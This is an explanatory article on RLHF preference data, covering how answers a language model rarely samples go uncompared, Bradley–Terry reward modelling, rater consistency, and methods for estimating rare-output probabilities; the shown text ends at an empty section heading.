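# Testing human preferences with answers a language model would almost never give

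## Preference comparisons and the answers that never enter them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or give useful advice. Because nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise directly, developers show people several answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable. Researchers call these records preference data.

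In most preference data, language models wrote all the candidate answers. A person's choice between two answers can show a preference for shorter, kinder or more accurate ones, but only if the two differ in that respect. Answers that the models almost never produce don't get compared, so the data contain no direct evidence of how people would judge them.

### How raters' choices train a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. The team started from GPT-3, a base model, meaning a language model trained only on raw text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts (users' inputs), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then acted as raters, ranking several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of these answers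 came from the model trained on the contractors' examples. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers raters would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring answers. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model's probabilities drifted from their values before this stage, because a model trained only to raise the score tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

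Raters in that project saw four to nine answers at a time. Later projects usually show two to four. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives four as the usual maximum, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a set-up with two answers per prompt, each from a different model.

Researchers call the language model in this loop the policy. For a prompt x, the policy gives every possible answer y a probability, π(y | x), and sampling means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines preference data as pairs of answers that a policy sampled and a person then judged. A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of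 fractions are unwieldy, so researchers use the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) divides this sum by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths comparable.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B is

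P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When the two scores are equal, answer A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers, and those have to come from comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that the Bradley–Terry model was first used to rate players in games, whereas language data contains only sparse comparisons among a limited number of answers. For answers that were never compared,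 the reward model has to generalise from similar text that raters saw.

### Rare, but not impossible

A policy's sampling distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each answer under stated prompts and settings. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) treat both answers in a comparison as independent draws from this distribution. If the policy produces answer i with probability μ_i and answer j with probability μ_j, a comparison draws i first and j second with probability μ_i × μ_j. Unless they state otherwise, Chen and colleagues assume that every μ is above zero, because nobody can learn about an answer from comparisons if it is never drawn.

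A language model literally meets that assumption for every string of text. At each step, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting probabilities are never exactly zero, so any token can follow any other, and any answer, however odd, has some probability and in that sense lies within the distribution.

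Deployed systems rarely sample from the full softmax, however. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains that doing so often lets in unnatural, low-probability tokens, and that truncation methods address this by setting the probabilities of part of the vocabulary to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced to cut off what it calls the "unreliable tail", keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. If an answer contains even one excluded token, the model cannot produce it under those settings, though it could with truncation turned off.

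A preference study needs to consider the combined probability of all answers of some *kind*, where the kind depends on an attribute, a property that the study varies, such as religious framing, warmth or length. The probability of an exact string is a poor measure because it is tiny even for ordinary answers. An unremarkable answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-likelihood of about −21 and a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Raters will practically never see that exact string twice, yet they may see hundreds of answers very like it. A cutoff at zero probability is also a poor choice, because no answer has zero probability unless decoding is truncated, and the excluded answers would then change whenever someone changed a decoding setting.

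If a kind of answer has a probability of 0.001 per sample, the chance that four independent samples include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%. The same calculation for other probabilities shows how quickly a kind of answer becomes rare in sets of four as its probability falls. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the bound used in the last column. If an answer of the wanted kind has probability γ, then (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) samples are enough to include one with probability at least 1 − ε.

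| Probability per sample | Four-answer sets with at least one, per 10,000 | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,439 | about 30 |
| 0.01 | 394 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 40 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | about 30,000 |

If a kind of answer had a probability of 0.001 on each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts, it would have appeared for about 130 prompts with four answers per prompt, and for about 300 with nine. A comparison between two different kinds, each with that probability, is far less likely, because only about one four-answer set in 83,000 would contain both.

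"Outside the sampling distribution" thus means "so improbable that ordinary sampling would almost never show it to a rater", and the threshold for "almost never" depends on how much data someone plans to collect. Forty sets may be enough for a rough estimate of one average effect, but they are far too few to show whether the effect differs between countries, or between prompts about grief and prompts about cooking. The label is also relative to a particular policy, prompts and settings, since an answer that one model hardly ever gives may be routine for another. Estimating such a probability for a real model is a separate task.

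### What the choices could mean

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Unless the model produces both kinds at a non-negligible rate, the data will contain no comparison between them, and the reward model cannot learn that preference. They compare this to offering an apple and a banana to someone who wants a *mamey*, a tropical fruit. The person will pick one, perhaps the apple, and the data will show a preference for apples. In their own survey, many people did choose kinds of answer that current models seldom give.

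Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the working assumption that the best comparisons are "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the current family of models. Developers collect data this way because each model has its own writing habits, and a reward model has to be accurate on the answers it will score during training. The chapter also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown with it, and that every answer shown may be wrong.

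A preference data set doesn't show whether raters' choices express values that would hold for any answer or only rank the kinds of answers this model tends to produce. If raters usually pick the warmer of two answers, they may value warmth. But this model's warm answers may also tend to be more detailed, or raters may like warmth within the narrow range the model covers and find anything beyond it cloying. Comparisons among the model's ordinary answers cannot always distinguish these explanations. Ouyang and colleagues give a related caution about InstructGPT, which they describe as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group and not to any broader notion of "human values". The set of answers on offer limits the result as much as the choice of raters does.

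In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out how far the scores depend on the model that supplied the answers, for one common way of collecting preference data. The model samples N answers, a judge picks the best as the chosen answer, and another answer serves as the rejected one. In the simplest version of their analysis, the judge never errs and the rejected answer is a new sample from the same model. Bradley–Terry training then recovers, up to a constant, the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often an answer comes out as best of N divided by how often the model produces it. When no single answer takes up much of the probability, this ratio is close to N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the model's output that the answer beats.

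For example, with N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the model's output outscores one that beats 45% by 3 × ln(0.90/0.45), or about 2.1, so the fitted reward model gives the first answer an 89% chance of winning. If the samples came from a different model that seldom produces middling answers, the same two answers might beat 90% and 80% of its output. The difference in scores would then shrink to 0.35 and the predicted chance to 59%, even though the judge's opinion of the two answers hasn't changed.

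The two answers keep their order after the switch, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this always happens in this setting for answers with a probability above zero. Their result assumes a judge who ranks everything on a single consistent scale. Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They study a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, and show that for some perfectly consistent preference orders, the choice of sampling distribution alone can put the best answer at any rank except the last. Whether an ordering found among a model's usual answers extends to unusual ones therefore depends partly on the raters, and testing this requires showing them the unusual answers.

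### Building the missing answers

A constructed option is an answer made deliberately for a comparison rather than drawn from the policy by ordinary sampling. One way to make one is to edit a single attribute of an ordinary answer, such as adding a religious framing while leaving the advice unchanged. Another is to get improbable answers from the policy itself, using unusual decoding settings or prompts that ask for content it would not produce unprompted. The answer can also come from another model, a person or a template.

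All three share a confound, since raters may judge an unfamiliar answer on its strangeness rather than its content. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites some support for this worry from earlier work, in which annotators tended to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers were matched on correctness.

An answer can be improbable because of its content or because of its wording. Zhang and colleagues use "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength" as their example of a spiritual reply to a user struggling with a loss. The English is fluent and the sentiment would be unsurprising on a condolence card, but a model that usually gives secular replies may hardly ever offer it. "Of time, the mending in you will be having a need" gives the common secular advice that healing takes time, but the phrasing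 is rare.

Both sentences could have the same low log-likelihood, so a researcher cannot tell from that number alone which kind of rarity a constructed option has. How the option was constructed gives some indication. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that human writing does not sit at the most probable end of a model's distribution, so text can be hard to predict without being defective, but text sampled to be improbable often is defective. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the token probabilities, correlates only weakly with judged novelty and more strongly with incoherence. A study that generated its religious condolences this way could easily show raters religious content in broken sentences, and a rater who rejected them might have had no objection to the religion.

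## What a comparison outside the usual output can and cannot show

A comparison that includes an unusual answer can separate raters who would welcome it from raters who would reject it, even if the two groups make the same choices among ordinary answers. But raters may choose or avoid the unusual answer for several reasons, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

### What ordinary comparisons leave open

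Only differences between scores matter under the Bradley–Terry model, so Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) allow for one unknown constant per prompt in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If a chain of comparisons connects all the answers to a prompt, this constant shifts their scores equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. But if the answers fall into groups that raters never compared with each other, each group has its own unknown constant.

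Suppose a grieving user could receive one of four replies, where A and B are secular and C and D are religious. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and C to D 73% of the time, but nobody has compared a secular reply with a religious one. Scores of 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D fit these choices perfectly. Adding 5 to both religious scores, or subtracting 5 from both, fits them just as well. Under these three sets of scores, C would beat A 50%, 99% and less than 1% of the time, respectively. More comparisons within the pairs would not narrow that range.

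A few comparisons across the gap would determine the scores of C and D relative to those of A and B. If C wins 60 of 100 comparisons with A, its lead is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, which puts C at 1.41 and D at 0.41. The model then predicts that C would beat B about 80% of the time, even though raters never compared the two.

In practice, a reward model still scores answers from an unconnected group, because it generalises from similar text. That generalisation can fail even when all the answers differ along a single scale. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10 and the policy only produces answers at levels 3 to 5. For one rater, Ana, each extra level of warmth adds 0.5 to the score. Another rater, Ben, agrees with her up to level 5, but for him each level beyond that subtracts 0.5.

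| Levels compared | Ana picks the warmer answer | Ben picks the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 3 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 against 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 8 against 5 | 82% | 18% |

Ten comparisons at level 8 would usually be enough to tell Ana from Ben, which no amount of ordinary data can do. But if their choices were pooled, the warmer answer would win half the time at level 8, and researchers could wrongly conclude that neither of them cares about warmth any more. Comparisons at one unusual level also don't establish preferences across the whole scale. Ana might turn against warmth at level 9, and Ben's preference might peak at 6 and then drop more steeply.

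### Three accounts of a rater's choice

Raters may have stable values. If so, Ana likes warmth whatever the alternatives are, and her choices among ordinary answers come from a preference that also applies to unusual ones. Researchers should then expect transfer, at least for raters whose preferences have no turning point like Ben's.

Alternatively, raters may judge each answer against the options they usually see. Someone who has read hundreds of replies at levels 3 to 5 may find level 8 gushing, while someone used to level 7 may hardly notice it. A similar problem can arise in surveys where respondents make several choices in a row. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto assume that earlier choices don't affect later ones, but warn that this fails if respondents use what they saw earlier as a reference point. They suggest comparing each respondent's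 first choice with the later ones. A preference study could also randomly assign raters to read warm or cool answers before the test. If the warm group is more tolerant of level 8, the preference depends at least partly on recent exposure.

It is also possible that raters have no preference until somebody asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much RLHF data may have this problem. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They sort raters' responses into four types:

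- non-attitudes, which people give to complete the task although they have no opinion;
- constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind;
- measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task;
- genuine preferences, which can still be weak or unsettled.

They propose four consistency checks to tell these apart. A rater can score the same item again on another day, score a reworded version, see the options in a different order, or judge several items that involve the same value. None of these checks detects a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when others take it to mean "informative", because that rater is consistently answering a different question.

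Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to two existing data sets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. The team compared the scores each person gave to very similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because the 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in meaning. For the three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing.

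In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The team classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The team chose all 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, so the counts describe unstable scores and don't measure how often raters lack an opinion.

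In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. But part of the link between consistency and higher scores could arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

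They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with wording and type of content. They agree that there are richer statistical models that could absorb the noise, but argue that a response with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the framing. They concede that it is still an open question how common the problem is across RLHF data and how it affects trained models.

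Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence consists of scores, so it bears only loosely on comparisons. A rater whose use of the scale drifts could score an answer 87 one week and 54 another, yet prefer it to the same rival both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. But they also expect people to construct judgements when a situation is new to them, and constructed options are new to raters by design. For example, a rater with firm views about prayer may have no views about chatbots that offer it if they have never seen one do so.

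Repeating a comparison helps to separate the three accounts. Raters with stable values should make the same choice each time, even if the comparison is reworded or follows a different set of answers. Raters whose choices depend on the options they usually see should be consistent on repetition, but their choices should shift when the earlier answers change. Raters who improvise should shift even when only the wording or the occasion changes. The same person may fit different accounts for different attributes.

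### Measuring the effect inside and outside

To compare ordinary answers with unusual ones, a study needs a measure that means the same thing for both. The log odds of a choice is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of making it, and under the Bradley–Terry model it equals the difference between the two scores. Let y₁ be an answer with the attribute, y₀ a matching answer without it, and c an opponent that each of them faces in turn. The effect of the attribute is then

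effect = log odds of choosing y₁ over c − log odds of choosing y₀ over c.

The opponent's score cancels out, leaving the effect r(y₁) − r(y₀). A study estimates this effect once with versions of y₁ and y₀ from inside the sampling distribution and once with versions from outside it. Transfer means the effect is the same in both cases.

Measuring the effect in percentage points instead of log odds can change the conclusion. Suppose warmth raises an ordinary answer's chance of beating its opponent from 50% to 73%, and raises the chance for an oddly phrased answer, which raters like less overall, from 12% to 27%. The gain falls from 23 percentage points to 15, but the log odds rise by 1 in both cases, because odd phrasing lowers them by 2 with or without warmth. Log odds are the natural choice if raters' dislike of odd phrasing simply adds to everything else they feel about an answer. A study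 should state that assumption before reporting that an attribute transfers.

An answer can be outside the distribution because an attribute takes an extreme value, such as warmth at level 8, or because an ordinary amount of warmth appears in an otherwise unusual answer. The first kind tests whether the preference continues at extreme levels of the attribute, and the second tests whether it holds when the rest of the answer is different. In either case, the effect inside the distribution and the effect outside it can compare in four ways.

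| Effect outside, compared with inside | What it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Raters weigh the attribute in the same way in unfamiliar answers | The study was too small to detect a change, or the constructed options were barely unusual |
| Smaller, in the same direction | The attribute matters less to raters beyond the usual range | Raters found the answers hard to judge and chose partly at random, or opposing groups of raters cancelled out |
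| Reversed | Raters like the attribute only up to a point, as Ben does | Strangeness grew along with the attribute and raters disliked that, or other attributes changed too |
| Clear outside, absent inside | The policy's narrow range had hidden a real preference | The attribute stood out, and raters improvised an opinion or guessed what the study was testing |

Random choices can make a measured effect much smaller. Suppose raters would normally pick a warm answer over an otherwise equally good one 73% of the time. If they choose at random in 40% of the comparisons, they will pick the warm answer only 64% of the time. The measured effect then falls from 1 to 0.57 in log-odds, even though the raters value warmth as much as before. The comparison therefore needs separate controls for strangeness, because a smaller or reversed effect has no clear meaning without them.

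### The precedent of conjoint experiments

Political scientists have addressed part of this problem. In a conjoint survey experiment, a computer creates two profiles, for example of election candidates, by picking their attributes at random, and respondents choose between them. Hainmueller and colleagues ran one with 311 respondents and eight attributes, including religion, income and age. These attributes can combine into 186,624 profiles, but respondents rated only 3,466, so most profiles never appeared.

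Hainmueller and colleagues summarise such data with the average marginal component effect. For income, a researcher would take a rich candidate and a poor one who are otherwise identical, pair each with the same opponent, and find the difference in their chances of being chosen. The researcher would repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and average the differences, weighting each combination by its probability. Random assignment lets researchers estimate this average without observing every combination. Because the result depends on the weights, an attribute's average effect can change when the distribution of the other attributes changes.

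The analyst may choose any weights, as long as every combination given weight had some chance of appearing in the experiment. In a study of attitudes to immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded a few implausible profiles, such as research scientists with no formal education. They note that effects involving those profiles then can't be estimated without extra assumptions. Ordinary preference data resemble a conjoint experiment whose weights come from the policy, with many combinations getting almost no weight even though nobody decided to exclude them. These data also lack random assignment, so the effects of warmth and detail can be confounded.

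In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show how much the weights can matter. They reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. The original design made every value of an attribute equally likely, so two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights. Only three of 296 real Republican legislators held either position. De la Cuesta and colleagues used weights taken from real members of Congress to recalculate the effect of a candidate being a woman.

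| Distribution of the other attributes | Effect of being a woman on a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| All values equally likely | −0.09 percentage points |
| Republican legislators | −1.98 percentage points |
| Democratic legislators | +5.69 percentage points |

The effect seemed absent because a penalty for one kind of candidate offset an advantage for another. The last two figures come from simulations, not from new respondents, and depend on the statistical model that the team fitted to the original choices. For presidential candidates, the effect was similar under all three distributions. The team's formula explains the contrast. The gap between two averages depends on the product of how strongly the attribute interacts with the others and how much the distributions differ. If there is no interaction, even a very different set of profiles gives the same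 average.

The same arithmetic can produce a false reversal in a preference study. Suppose warmth adds 1 to the log odds in short answers and subtracts 0.5 in long ones. If 90% of a policy's answers are short, the average effect is +0.85. If 90% of the constructed options are long, it is −0.35. The sign flips because the researcher wrote longer answers, even though raters' opinions about warmth haven't changed for answers of either length. Matching on one obvious attribute may not be enough to prevent this. In a separate analysis of the congressional data, de la Cuesta and colleagues attribute less than 20% of the gap between the original and Democratic averages to the candidate's party, with the rest spread over many attributes.

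Reweighting ordinary data avoids the work of constructing new answers, but it loses much of the information in the data when the answers of interest are rare. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 ordinary comparisons involve a religious reply, and a researcher wants an average in which half do. Each of the ten then gets a weight of 500, each of the others gets a weight of about 0.5, and the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to 40. If no comparison involves a religious reply, reweighting cannot produce that average.

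Researchers differ on which weights to use. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason for others. De la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed used equal weights, and they argue that researchers should choose the distribution to suit the question. They also defend using profiles that are rare or absent in the real world when a theory calls for them, such as tax plans that no legislature would pass. In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues have since defended the average effect as a meaningful summary of people's preferences whatever distribution the experiment uses. But averages over different distributions still aren't interchangeable, so researchers running a preference study need to state which distribution their "outside" effect averages over, and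 preferably use the same mix of length, detail and topic inside and outside the usual output.

### What a positive result changes in training

Suppose that a study passes these tests and finds that raters really do prefer an answer the policy almost never gives. Whether training makes that answer common depends on the size of the preference and on the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Developers usually set this penalty as a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Kim and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that balances reward against the penalty. Its probability for an answer y is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model, meaning the policy before this stage of training. For two answers A and B, it follows that

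π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If A is one millionth as likely as B under the reference model and β is 0.1, A needs a reward advantage of 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.38, to become as likely as B. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that means raters must choose A over B about 80% of the time. With β at 0.01, the required advantage falls to 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% preference for A. With β at 1, it rises to 13.8, or a million choices of A for every choice of B. The same formula applies to the combined probability of all answers of one kind, if they all have the same advantage.

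If rewards are capped, training may be unable to make a rare answer more likely than a common one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each answer a probability within a fixed factor of the reference model's. With a KL penalty of 0.1, training can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that starts at one millionth of its rival's probability would still be about 45 times less likely after training, even if it earned the highest possible reward and its rival the lowest.

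The formula describes the best policy but not how training would find it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using answers sampled from that policy. An answer with a probability of one in a million would take about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of appearing, according to the bound from Hanneke and colleagues. A developer could avoid having to sample such an answer by training the policy directly on pairs that contain the constructed option.

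A coverage coefficient measures how well one distribution of answers represents another. In its simplest form, it is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all answers, where π is the policy that a developer wants to learn and μ is the distribution that supplied the data. Suppose the ideal policy would give religious replies half the time, but only 0.1% of the replies in the data are religious. If the relative frequencies of replies within each kind are the same in both distributions, the coefficient is 500. Kim and colleagues study methods that learn from a fixed batch of n comparisons between answers sampled from the reference model. They prove that in the worst case, once n is large, the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to the coverage coefficient divided by n. A coefficient 500 times higher can therefore require 500 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

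Kim and colleagues use a less strict coefficient, based on features of the answers rather than the answers themselves. It is the smallest number C for which the features vary at most C times as much under the ideal policy as in the data. Suppose warmth is the only feature and a rater's score is linear in warmth, as Ana's is. Data spread evenly over levels 3 to 5 have a variance of 0.67, and an ideal policy spread evenly over levels 3 to 8 has a variance of 2.92, so the coefficient is only 4.4. The ordinary data would do quite well, even though they contain nothing above level 5.

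To allow for raters like Ben, the model needs another feature, the number of levels above 5. That feature is zero in every ordinary answer, so the data can't determine its coefficient. Whether ordinary comparisons are enough therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of people's preferences that they can't test.

Developers might reach the missing answers gradually, by collecting new comparisons after each round of training. Kim and colleagues prove that this is very efficient in their model, because each round changes the policy in a way that makes the next batch more informative. But each batch has to exceed a threshold size that depends on coverage, and rare answers are hard to cover. They also show that a method that deliberately chooses which answers to compare removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. This supports choosing comparisons deliberately, though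 the proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and scores that are linear in known features.

Successful training would also change what people are used to. If raters chose religious replies because they value them, the preference should persist when the model gives such replies every day, but it may fade if raters chose them partly because the replies stood out among secular ones. A developer can find out by repeating the comparison with the newly trained model.

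## Checking that the model would almost never give a response

A researcher who writes a religious reply to a grieving user may assume that the policy would hardly ever give one. If that is wrong, the study compares ordinary answers with each other. The researcher can check by scoring the reply with the policy, which shows how improbable its exact text is, or by sampling from the policy repeatedly, which shows how often it gives replies of that kind. Only sampling gives direct evidence of what raters would see, but scoring takes little compute and can show which words make a reply unusual.

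### Fixing the conditions

Either check holds only for the conditions tested, so researchers need to fix the model version, the prompt, the temperature, any truncation and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Small changes can have large effects. Suppose a reply turns religious only if the model picks a token that has a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has a 99% chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduces the 1% to about 0.05%. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 for all their samples in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

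A study that shows raters only a few prompts should sample each of them heavily. Taking 3,000 samples from one prompt shows how often the model gives a response to that prompt. Spreading them over 3,000 prompts shows only the average rate. If a policy gave religious replies half the time to one prompt in 2,000 and never otherwise, one sample from each of 3,000 prompts would miss those replies nearly half the time.

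### Scoring the option against the model's own answers

If a model's weights are public, a researcher can run the model on the prompt and the answer to get the log-likelihood of every token. The researcher can then compare the answer's total log-likelihood with those of answers the model itself gives to the same prompt. This comparison is needed because even ordinary answers are improbable. For example, a 200-token answer that averages −0.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm) has a total of −100, or a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and may still be ordinary.

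Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain in *LLM Probability Concentration* that as a sampled answer gets longer, its average negative log-likelihood per token approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, which measures how spread out those distributions are. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variation between samples shrank rapidly within the first ten tokens. Long answers from the same policy therefore tend to have similar average log-likelihoods per token.

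Those averages depend on the model and the task. Yang and colleagues convert entropy into a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. When writing stories, one base model had a branching factor of 4.05, which corresponds to an average of about −1.40 nats per token. After instruction and preference training, the branching factor fell to 2.17, or about −0.77 nats. On science exam questions, at a lower temperature, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28, or about −0.25 nats. An answer averaging −0.5 nats would be unusually predictable for a story but less predictable than a typical exam answer.

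A researcher could sample 200 answers from the model, score those answers and the option with the model's untruncated probabilities, and report where the option ranks among them.

Researchers should report both the total and the average log-probability, since each can mislead. A garbled 20-token reply averaging −3 per token has a total of −60, so it looks more probable than the ordinary 200-token answer at −100. The average corrects for length but can hide a single improbable token that changes the whole reply. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers the average of a 200-token answer by less than 0.05, yet the reply may turn religious at that token. The tokens after it can have ordinary probabilities, because the model computes them given the religious opening.

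Listing the least likely tokens and their positions therefore helps. The option probably has rare content if they are words like "faith" and "prayer", or rare wording if they are scattered over prepositions and word endings. Yang and colleagues found that training could cut the branching factor at the start of an answer from 12 to 1.2, so an option with an unusual opening can get a low score whatever follows. If a study is about content, the option should keep the policy's usual opening where possible.

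A very rare token in a response doesn't prove that the model rarely gives that *kind* of response. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, had a Qwen model write a very short story beginning with "In" and forced it to continue with tokens from far down its ranking of possible next tokens. The token ranked 10,002nd led to a story set in "Eco-Station 42", and the one ranked 42,273rd led to a story beginning "In cartoons". Both stories were fluent and whimsical and had a heroine called Elara.

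A high score can also be misleading. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, searched for hard-to-read text from TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They found completions that no person would write but that had high log-likelihoods, including one that repeated "ru" more than 50 times. An option that scores well above the policy's own samples is therefore as suspect as one that scores well below them.

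### Estimating how often the kind of answer occurs

A researcher finds out how often the policy gives religious replies by sampling many answers and counting the religious ones. The researcher has to define "religious" first, because answers that mention prayer and answers that offer faith as a comfort can occur at very different rates.

Often the count is zero, and the usual formula for a confidence interval then breaks down, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. But the bound from Hanneke and colleagues implies that n samples have at least a 95% chance of including a kind of answer with a rate of 3/n, so if none turns up, 3/n is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. Zero religious replies in 300 samples means a rate of at most about 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no such replies.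 Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

If a few cases turn up, the Wilson interval still works. Dorman and colleagues used it for their direct samples. Two cases in 3,000 give an estimate of 0.07%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.24%.

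A bound of 0.1% is enough for many preference studies, because at most about 40 in 10,000 four-answer sets would contain such an answer. Plain sampling can't practically measure much lower rates. When a rate is far below 1/n, the count in n samples is almost always zero and can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). Dorman and colleagues sampled 4.2 million completions from their small model and still had few or none at the extremes.

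Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a rate near 1 in 100,000 may take about a million direct samples, and offer a method that needs less computation for models with public weights. Suppose a model starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the method uses the model's internal activations to sort the partial replies into groups, and two replies seem to be heading towards religion. The method copies those two until there are 50, which split their combined weight of 0.02 equally, and thins the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100. If ten of the 50 copies end up religious and none of the other replies do, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Real runs repeat the sorting several times. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that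 the estimate is right on average however the method sorts the replies, though poor sorting makes it less precise.

### When the classifier is wrong

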